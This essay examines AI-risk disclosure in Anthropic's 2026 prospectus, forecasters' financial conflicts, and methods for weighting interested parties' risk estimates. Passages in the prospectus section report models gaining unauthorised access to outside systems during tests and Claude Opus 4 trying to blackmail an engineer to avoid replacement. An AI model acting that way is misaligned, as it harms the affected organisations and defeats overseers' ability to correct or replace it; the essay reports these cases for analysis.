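Under SEC rules, a prospectus must describe the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A company could therefore have to disclose a 1% chance of losing $500 billion, because the expected loss is $5 billion.

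Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a registration statement that misstates a material fact or misleads by leaving one out. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. Damages are roughly the price paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares are worth when the buyer sues. Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each. If the prospectus had hidden a serious safety failure and the shares fell to $50 when the failure became public, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

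Adding another danger to its list of risks does a company much less financial harm. Anthropic published 93 pages of risks and still priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors had lowered their valuations in the weeks before, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) links the drop to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares, not to the warnings.

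Stating a probability is legally riskier for a company than giving a general warning. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out important facts about its basis. If a prospectus put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and investors later found a memo in which the company's safety staff had told executives it was 10%, the memo would be strong evidence against the company. The federal law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings, so a company's lawyers have good reason to write that AI "could" cause a catastrophe and leave out the number.

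Warning that something "could" happen can also expose a company to lawsuits. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a warning that someone could misuse its data, because someone had already misused it when Facebook gave the warning. The law therefore encourages companies to give details of past accidents but keep their warnings about future ones vague.

It also protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Extinction therefore gives nobody a financial reason to prefer one investment to another, and nobody could sue afterwards. The filing also describes smaller disasters with investors in mind. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any AI company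 could lead to a public backlash and strict regulation that "could adversely affect our business". The warning refers only indirectly to the people harmed in the incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus for AI.

### What Anthropic told investors and what it told the public

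Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI was not planning to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so there is no OpenAI prospectus to compare with Altman's public statements.

Anthropic's prospectus attributes concern about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers and regulators. This wording discloses that some employees are worried without committing the company to their view. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, finds the warnings unsurprising because Anthropic has long spoken publicly about such risks, and cites Amodei's estimates of between 10% and 25%. But none of the warnings from the filing quoted in news reports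 includes a probability.

The contrast with Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, is sharper. The State of AI reports that he wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The closest warning Mills quotes from the prospectus is that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The prospectus therefore describes a gap that might open up, not one that already exists, as Hubinger did. The two statements are compatible because today's models are not superintelligent, but an investor who read only the prospectus would probably be less worried.

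The State of AI had predicted before the filing that talk of extinction would become riskier once officers and directors had to sign it. The filing's mild wording fits that prediction. We still can't tell which version is closer to what Anthropic's leaders believe, because an employee can exaggerate the danger on social media and a lawyer can understate it in a filing.

The prospectus is more detailed about loss of control than most public statements, particularly about incidents that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals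 beyond their assigned tasks.

Anthropic also warns that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. It admits that it may become worse at measuring alignment as models learn to conceal their objectives. According to Nolan, it tells investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Investors need to know who would pay for such an accident, though an executive would have little reason to raise the subject in an interview.

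Journalists disagree about one of these warnings. Mills reports that Anthropic's models have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the concern is only about future systems. Such behaviour had already appeared in test results Anthropic published in 2025, in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The section has partly failed if careful readers can't tell whether a risk factor describes the past or the future.

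The prospectus is most reserved about safety commitments. It makes any slowdown depend on rivals and, according to thezvi, plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors have to pay those costs, even if the public may admire the company for accepting them.

Anthropic had already removed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb notes that the company did so in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion, and argues that each weakening of its safety policy came at a higher valuation. But the valuation rose at almost every funding round, so nearly any policy change would have fitted that pattern. Removing the promise also made the later prospectus easier to write, because the promise could no longer mislead investors.

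Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns buyers on its cover page that the company must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This warning will make it harder for shareholders who later object to an expensive delay to claim that they weren't told. The cover also states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of directors, but that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. People who own large stakes in Anthropic could therefore override the trustees, whom the company presents as financially disinterested.

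Anthropic's video for prospective buyers was more cheerful than the risk section, though both were addressed to the same audience in the same month. In the video, Amodei said that "if we do this right" AI could create "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also mentioned managing the risks.

### Analysts at the banks that sold Anthropic's shares

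Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks that sold Anthropic's shares, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Many of these banks also employ analysts who rate technology companies. FINRA now requires an underwriter's analysts to wait 10 days after an offering before they publish, but banks customarily wait 25 days, which for Anthropic would be mid-December 2026.

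In a standard notice on the front of its research reports, Morgan Stanley states that it "does and seeks to do business with companies covered in Morgan Stanley Research", that this could affect the objectivity of the research, and that investors should treat the research as only one factor in a decision. The notice is the same whether the bank earned $100 million from the company or nothing.

More specific disclosures appear at the back of the report. FINRA's Rule 2241 requires the bank to state whether it managed an offering for the company or received investment banking fees from it in the past twelve months, and whether it expects or will seek such fees in the next three months. The bank must also disclose any shares the analyst owns and any holding of its own of 1% or more. A bank in the underwriting group that published a report on Anthropic would therefore have to disclose its role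 in the offering, but not how much it earned. If the banks' fee was 1% of the $81.3 billion offering, they would have shared about $813 million.

The rule also makes banks publish the percentage of companies they rate "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the percentage in each category that are investment banking clients. If 60% of a bank's "buy" companies were clients but only 20% of its "sell" companies were, readers would have a reason to look more closely at its ratings. These figures are more useful than a general warning, although such a gap could also arise because companies that are doing well tend to hire banks more often.

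Investors will find it harder than usual to compare these analysts with unaffiliated ones, because so many large banks took part in the sale. None of the disclosures concerns AI risk itself. A typical price target covers the next twelve months, so an analyst can honestly recommend the shares while thinking that AI may be catastrophic in ten years, and need not say so in the report.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast and fund

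Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays about the future of AI, in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's alignment team until the company dismissed him that spring. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would match human researchers by 2027, and expected that by 2030 a single computing cluster might cost $1 trillion and use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States then produced. He thought people could learn to control systems much smarter than themselves, but had not yet done so and could easily fail.

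Around the same time, he founded an investment firm with the same name as the essays. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. It had bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, which would benefit from the construction he had predicted, and had invested in a few start-ups, including Anthropic.

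Some of these holdings are public because US investment managers with at least $100 million in listed American shares must report them on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The firm's 2025 filings included options to buy shares in Intel and a stake in Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that also rents out data centres for AI. The form leaves out private companies and short sales, in which an investor sells borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall. It includes put options, another way to bet on a fall. It values options by the shares they refer to, so options that cost $10 million can appear as a $100 million position. The fund's investment in Anthropic did not have to appear while the company was private. If the fund still owns listed Anthropic shares at the end of 2026, they should first appear in the filing due in February 2027.

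The essays' website discloses the conflict on its page about the author, which says that he founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence and names his main backers. Many forecasters disclose less, but readers have to find the page, and it does not list the firm's holdings or explain which parts of the forecast would make the firm money.

The fund gains if other investors come to expect more spending on AI, so his stake gives him a reason to forecast rapid progress. It does not clearly give him a reason to warn about control, because a public that took the warnings seriously might demand restrictions that would lower the value of the same shares. He may also have bought the shares because he believed the forecast, which would be a sign that he is sincere. Even then, changing his mind in public would now cost him money.

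The fund's profits also do not show that he was right about AI. Shares in power companies can rise because firms are building data centres, even if the models run there never match human researchers.

### Marc Andreessen's holdings and his case against fear

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and sits on Meta's board. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the firm's website in June 2023, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it has no motive to kill because it has no evolved drive to survive. A critic could reply that a system may cause harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, without wanting anything in the human sense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are a small example.

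Andreessen also discounted his opponents because of their interests. He accused some AI executives of seeking rules that would protect them from competition, and wrote that people employed to study AI risk "are paid to be doomers". His own views can be questioned on the same grounds, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in AI companies. It had led a funding round for the chatbot company Character.AI three months earlier, and TechCrunch had reported in April 2023 that it had bought OpenAI shares. It later invested in Mistral, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Strict safety rules could reduce the value of nearly all these investments, and might hurt young companies with few lawyers most.

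Readers can find out part of Andreessen's financial stake in AI. Meta has to report the shares he owns in it because he is a director. A standard notice on his firm's website links to a list of its investments, but the list gives no amounts and leaves out companies that have not given permission to be listed. Nobody outside the firm can easily calculate how much of his own wealth depends on AI. His essay doesn't disclose his investments alongside its claims about his opponents' motives, where readers would most need that information.

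### Would a duty to disclose work?

Existing rules mostly don't apply to either man's forecasts. Anyone a company pays to promote its shares must disclose the payment, but the rule doesn't require people to disclose shares they bought themselves. Investment advisers owe duties to their clients, but readers of a free essay are not clients. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of a genuine investment newsletter need not register as an adviser if it gives everyone the same advice. An essay that recommends no shares is even further from regulated advice. Fraud law still applies to someone who lies about a company in order to trade on the result, though a sincere forecast would not count as lying.

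A new law would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising to prevent deception. A forecast about AI is closer to scientific or political argument, which the Court protects much more strongly than advertising. In *Riley* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. The information was factual and relevant, but the state could have published it itself without forcing anyone to speak. A law that made everyone who publishes an AI forecast list their investments, including a blogger whose pension fund owns Nvidia shares, would probably fail for similar reasons.

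A narrower law might be upheld if it applied only to professional investors who use a forecast to attract clients, since that is much closer to advertising. Following *Riley*, Congress could also improve the public record, such as by requiring large funds to report private AI holdings as well as listed ones. Funds would then have to file a report with a regulator rather than include a statement in an essay. However, rivals could use the reports to copy a fund's investments, which is one reason the current form allows a 45-day delay.

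Publishers and event organisers can require disclosure more easily, because a private magazine can refuse an essay if its author won't disclose financial interests. Congressional committees can also set conditions for witnesses. The House of Representatives already asks outside witnesses about federal grants and payments from foreign governments, and could add a question about investments in the industry under discussion, which would make an indirect holding like Altman's harder to leave out.

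The disclosure could be short. An exact list of positions would be out of date within days, and few readers could interpret it. Aschenbrenner could instead write that he manages a fund invested mostly in companies that gain from AI construction, including a developer, and link to its latest filing. Andreessen could write that his firm owns shares in several AI developers that strict regulation would probably hurt. Readers would learn the kind of company, roughly how important the stake is and what would raise or lower its value, without seeing any trades.

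## Whether to discount an interested party's estimate, and by how much

A reader who learns that Aschenbrenner runs an AI fund still has to decide how much weight to give his forecast. Some critics would discount any warning from the industry as self-serving. Others think the industry benefits from reassurance instead, and suspect that low estimates of risk are too low. There is also a case for giving extra credence to warnings that cost the speaker money, for disregarding who the speaker is, and for weighting people by their forecasting record.

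### Warnings as a regulatory strategy

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules or officials meant to restrain them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Yann LeCun makes the same charge against AI executives in general.

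The usual explanation is that regulation burdens small firms more. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes audits as a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford and a start-up cannot. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, and all the revenue of one with $20 million. Legal liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would affect large companies too. The column criticizes Amodei for calling for audits in his September essay without mentioning liability.

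Andrew Ng, founder of the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks companies also want to block free models. A model that someone else publishes for anyone to use is a serious threat to a developer that has spent billions on training. Ng added that talk of wiping out humanity brings publicity and persuades investors that a technology is powerful, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

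In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, sees the warnings as a distraction and contrasts them with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1953 cigarette executives met in New York and agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives instead moved the discussion to future threats in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. Several signed a letter that March calling for a moratorium on new models, but none stopped developing them. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

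Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked. Serazio's (2026) explanation in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* requires even less planning. A sincere warning can also advertise the product, because customers who believe that AI could end civilisation will assume it can handle routine tasks such as answering email.

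The best reply comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) points out that many people with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. A reader could therefore discard every executive's estimate and still find considerable alarm. Alexander is less convincing when he counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, because Hinton worked for Google until he began warning the public in 2023.

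Alexander also shows that some of the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about superintelligence and safety in October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. At OpenAI in 2017, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley's proposal closely resembles the slowdown Amodei called for in 2026, so Amodei can't have invented the idea to help Anthropic's share offering, though he could have chosen to publicise it then because it had become useful.

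His November proposals answer part of the charge of regulatory capture. The law he wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and they would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had followed the rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A start-up would pay nothing for audits until it neared the frontier. The cartel objection still applies, because the law could slow a company just as it was about to overtake the leaders.

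The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes that accusation and adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, receives money from a philanthropy whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. If so, that is a reason to want a different auditor, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Much of the case against Anthropic's warnings likewise gives reasons to distrust the company's policies, and none of these critics estimates how much self-interest has raised the stated probability.

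### Reassurance as the company line

Garrison Lovely is suspicious when technology executives play down AI's risks. In Obsolete he describes their typical view, that AI will do enormous good and its risks are manageable, as "just what you'd expect from corporate executives". When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Andy Jassy of Amazon praised AI's benefits in a 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction.

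The companies' lobbying supports Lovely's case against the capture theory, which holds that warnings about AI risk are mainly a way to obtain regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that he calls the first real attempt at binding safety rules in the United States, and the governor vetoed it. If OpenAI was seeking regulation, it passed up an early chance to get some. A defender of the theory could answer that OpenAI wanted rules it had written itself.

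Past cases also support this position. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played them down. In medicine, company funding also usually biases results in favour of the company's product. A reader who knew only that an industry was assessing its own product would reasonably guess that it understated the danger.

Lovely does not propose raising low estimates by any amount, and caution is reasonable because many people with no stake in AI also give low numbers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a 2022 tournament in which experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. He said that the superforecasters might know too little about the subject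 or the experts might be biased towards alarm. Money is an unlikely explanation for the superforecasters' 1%. If an executive with a large shareholding gives the same figure, his stake is a reason to trust it less, but it does not prove that he would otherwise have said 6%.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

US courts usually exclude hearsay, which includes most second-hand reports of what someone said outside court. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a statement against interest. If the speaker is unavailable, a court can admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Similarly, an executive who asks for rules that would hurt his company seems to have little reason to invent the danger those rules address.

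Alexander comes closest to holding this position on AI. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares, and Jacob Coxon, who Alexander thinks probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Their cases are clearer than an executive's call for regulation, because neither man could expect the company to repay him.

The legal rule is also narrower than the everyday idea. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker, since people often mix damaging truths with convenient falsehoods. If an executive says "our models are dangerous, so the government should license developers," only the first claim deserves extra credence, because it may hurt his company while the second may help it.

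Sacks proposed a test of this kind in September 2026. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for permission, since they were the frontier. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

Anthropic partly met the test. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining (the longest and most expensive stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety-related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. The company would also wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it to improve the next one, much less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that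 he described the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Investors did not treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, after falling below the $83 offering price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) put the day's gain at 5%, which would have added roughly $1 billion to the value of Amodei's shares. The rise isn't a clean measure of how investors judged the delay, because the essay also described how Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Still, the rise in Anthropic's shares makes it hard to describe the announcement as a statement against interest.

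The value of such a signal depends on how likely an insincere person would be to send it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes his own warnings. If 60% of sincere executives would delay a model and only 20% of insincere ones would, a delay raises the probability that he is sincere to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If investors reward delays, so that 50% of insincere executives would delay too, the probability rises only to about 55%.

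Sacks gave another reason an insincere company might slow down. A damaging cyberattack would expose the company to lawsuits, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably, so he thought giving up some power for reliability was good business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, though delaying only itself would give Anthropic's rivals time to catch up.

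Even a costly warning shows only that the speaker is sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the people at AI companies who talk about extinction mean it, but sees no reason for everyone else to believe them.

### Judging the argument and ignoring the speaker

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected this approach in 1993, when medical journals were introducing rules on conflicts of interest. In the *JAMA* article *Conflict of Interest: The New McCarthyism in Science*, he argued that readers should judge work on its merits, and that labelling authors by their funding encourages people to dismiss work without examining it. Lovely takes a similar view of AI, writing that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting".

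This approach has a clear advantage when nearly everyone in the debate has a stake. Sacks has invested in technology companies, Ng sells courses on AI, and LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. If each side dismissed the other because of its finances, almost nobody would be left to listen to. Sacks's claim that Anthropic could slow down without new laws is true or false regardless of what he owns, and Anthropic's delay suggests he was at least partly right.

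Rothman's advice to judge work on its merits works for arguments but not for claims taken on trust. A security expert can evaluate Amodei's botnet scenario, but a listener who accepts his 25% estimate is relying on his judgement and has even less to examine than a reader of a company-funded drug trial.

When a company bases a claim on private evidence, outsiders have to take it partly on trust, so the company's financial stake is relevant. Sacks conceded to the two companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The stake matters much less once an outsider can repeat the test.

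### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Analysts have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The test questions come from the same field as the real question, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers: a low value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

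The method first scores calibration, meaning how well those stated chances match what happens. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The mismatch is the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals, where p is the expected share of answers in each interval and s is the expert's actual share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

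Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in the four intervals. Ana gets 1, 8, 10 and 1, so her calibration score is about 0.97. Ben's ranges are too narrow, so half of the true answers fall outside them, and he gets 5 in every interval. His score is about 0.0001.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also uses an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If Ben's information score is 2 and Ana's is 1, he still gets only about 0.03% of the total weight. Analysts often drop experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

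Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions is attractive for AI risk because nobody has to guess at their motives. If an executive's financial stake led him to exaggerate how fast AI would improve, he would do badly on questions about progress, and his estimates would automatically get less weight, regardless of how many shares he held.

An AI catastrophe has no similar past events from which to draw test questions for forecasters, and we would learn little from the outcome about whose estimate was better. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 10% and an executive puts it at 25%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence favours the outsider by only 1.2 to 1, because the outsider gave that outcome a 90% chance and the executive gave it 75%. Precautions complicate the comparison further. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on what people choose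 to do, so a warning that prompted effective safeguards could later look like a false alarm.

Near-term questions could serve as proxies for the catastrophe, but experience with them is discouraging. In its project with people worried about AI and sceptics, the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' estimates closer together. According to Karger, the best question would on average close only about one point of the roughly 25-point gap between their initial estimates.

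One reason is that the two groups already agreed on much of what such questions would test. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental tasks by 2100. A good record of predicting such progress would therefore be little evidence of which group was right about the danger. Questions about loss of control seem more useful. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. They gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, so the question did little on average to close the gap between the groups.

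Experts could be tested on how well they predict the number of models that will gain unauthorised access to outside systems next year, the damage AI-run cyberattacks will do, and how often outside evaluators will disagree with a developer's threshold findings. Amodei's warning in September 2026 about a botnet within 6–12 months could be one of the predictions tested. Scoring people would take dozens of such predictions, given as ranges and recorded in advance. Even then, an executive could answer the checkable questions honestly to gain credibility and skew only the estimate that nobody can check.

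### Shifting an estimate or giving it less weight

People use "discounting" to mean either shifting an estimate or giving it less weight. A reader who knows the direction of a bias can shift the estimate to correct for it, as professional investors did when they treated a bank's "hold" recommendation as a reason to sell. If the direction is unknown, a shift is as likely to make the estimate worse as better. The reader can instead give the estimate less weight and rely more on other people's estimates.

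Both adjustments are easy to calculate in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 10% has log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 and 25% has −1.10. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65, and the result always converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%.

Suppose an outsider puts the risk at 10% and an executive puts it at 25%. With equal weights, the average log-odds are (−2.20 − 1.10) ÷ 2 = −1.65, or about 16%. If the reader gives the executive a quarter of the weight, the average is ¾ × (−2.20) + ¼ × (−1.10) = −1.92, or about 13%. If the reader also thinks the executive overstates the risk by 0.5 in log-odds, the executive's −1.10 becomes −1.60 before averaging.

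| Treatment of the executive | His estimate after any shift | His weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight as the outsider | 25% | 1/2 | 16% |
| Less weight | 25% | 1/4 | 13% |
| Less weight, and he overstates by 0.5 | 17% | 1/4 | 11% |
| Less weight, and he understates by 0.5 | 35% | 1/4 | 14% |

If the executive's estimate gets a quarter of the weight, the combined estimate is 11% or 14%, depending on the direction of the bias. With equal weights, the same two shifts would give 13% and 20%. Giving the executive's estimate less weight therefore partly protects a reader who is wrong about the direction of the executive's bias.

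Giving the executive's estimate a weight of a quarter, however, implies a larger bias than it may seem to. A common rule is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error. Assume that both people would typically be off by 1 in log-odds without any stake, and that the executive's stake adds a bias of 0.5 in an unknown direction. This raises his variance from 1 to 1.25 and lowers his weight only from 50% to 44%. To justify a weight of a quarter, his typical bias would have to be about 1.4, enough to move his estimate from either 7.5% or 58% to the 25% he announced. Some critics of the industry may believe his bias is that large, but they should state that assumption when they discount his estimate this heavily.

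The method fails for an executive who says 0%, as Jensen Huang did about the world ending in 2030. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so giving his estimate any weight makes the combined estimate zero. A reader could substitute a small number, but the result depends heavily on which one. If the outsider says 10% and the executive has a quarter of the weight, replacing his 0% with 0.1% gives about 3%, while replacing it with 0.001% gives about 1%. Shifting a very low estimate also has little effect. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of an executive's 1% raises it only to 1.6%, and reaching 10% would require multiplying his odds by 11.

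### Inside knowledge and shared errors

The example treats the executive as no better informed than the outsider, but his job at a developer may have let him see unreleased models and internal incident reports. That access is the main reason to ask him, and a reader who discounts him only because of his employer ignores it. Suppose it halves his variance before bias, from 1 to 0.5. Adding 0.25 for a bias in an unknown direction raises his variance to 0.75, still lower than the outsider's. He should then get 57% of the weight, and the combined estimate would rise to about 17%, slightly above the result with equal weights.

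It is uncertain how much inside knowledge helps. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* disputes the common assumption that the people who build AI know best how dangerous it is. Building a model requires different knowledge from predicting how governments, criminals and companies will use it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. A chief executive may be one step removed, since he mostly hears about experiments from the staff who run them. His confidence that AI is safe, or that it is dangerous, could then be a reason to treat his estimate with caution.

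The calculation also assumes that the two people's errors are independent. Karpf observes that nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, a network of people interested in reasoning and the future of AI. According to Prospect, Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable", but this is weak confirmation if both men rely on the same arguments. The worried academics in Alexander's survey also provide weaker confirmation to the extent that they learned those arguments from people at AI companies.

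Shared errors limit how much accuracy improves when more experts are consulted. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the variance of the average of n estimates is 0.5 + 0.5/n times that of a single estimate. For 100 experts this is 0.505, slightly worse than the 0.5 that two independent experts would achieve, and adding more people from the same community would never bring it below 0.5. Sceptics can share errors too. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and if that is a poor guide to a new technology, most of them will err in the same direction.
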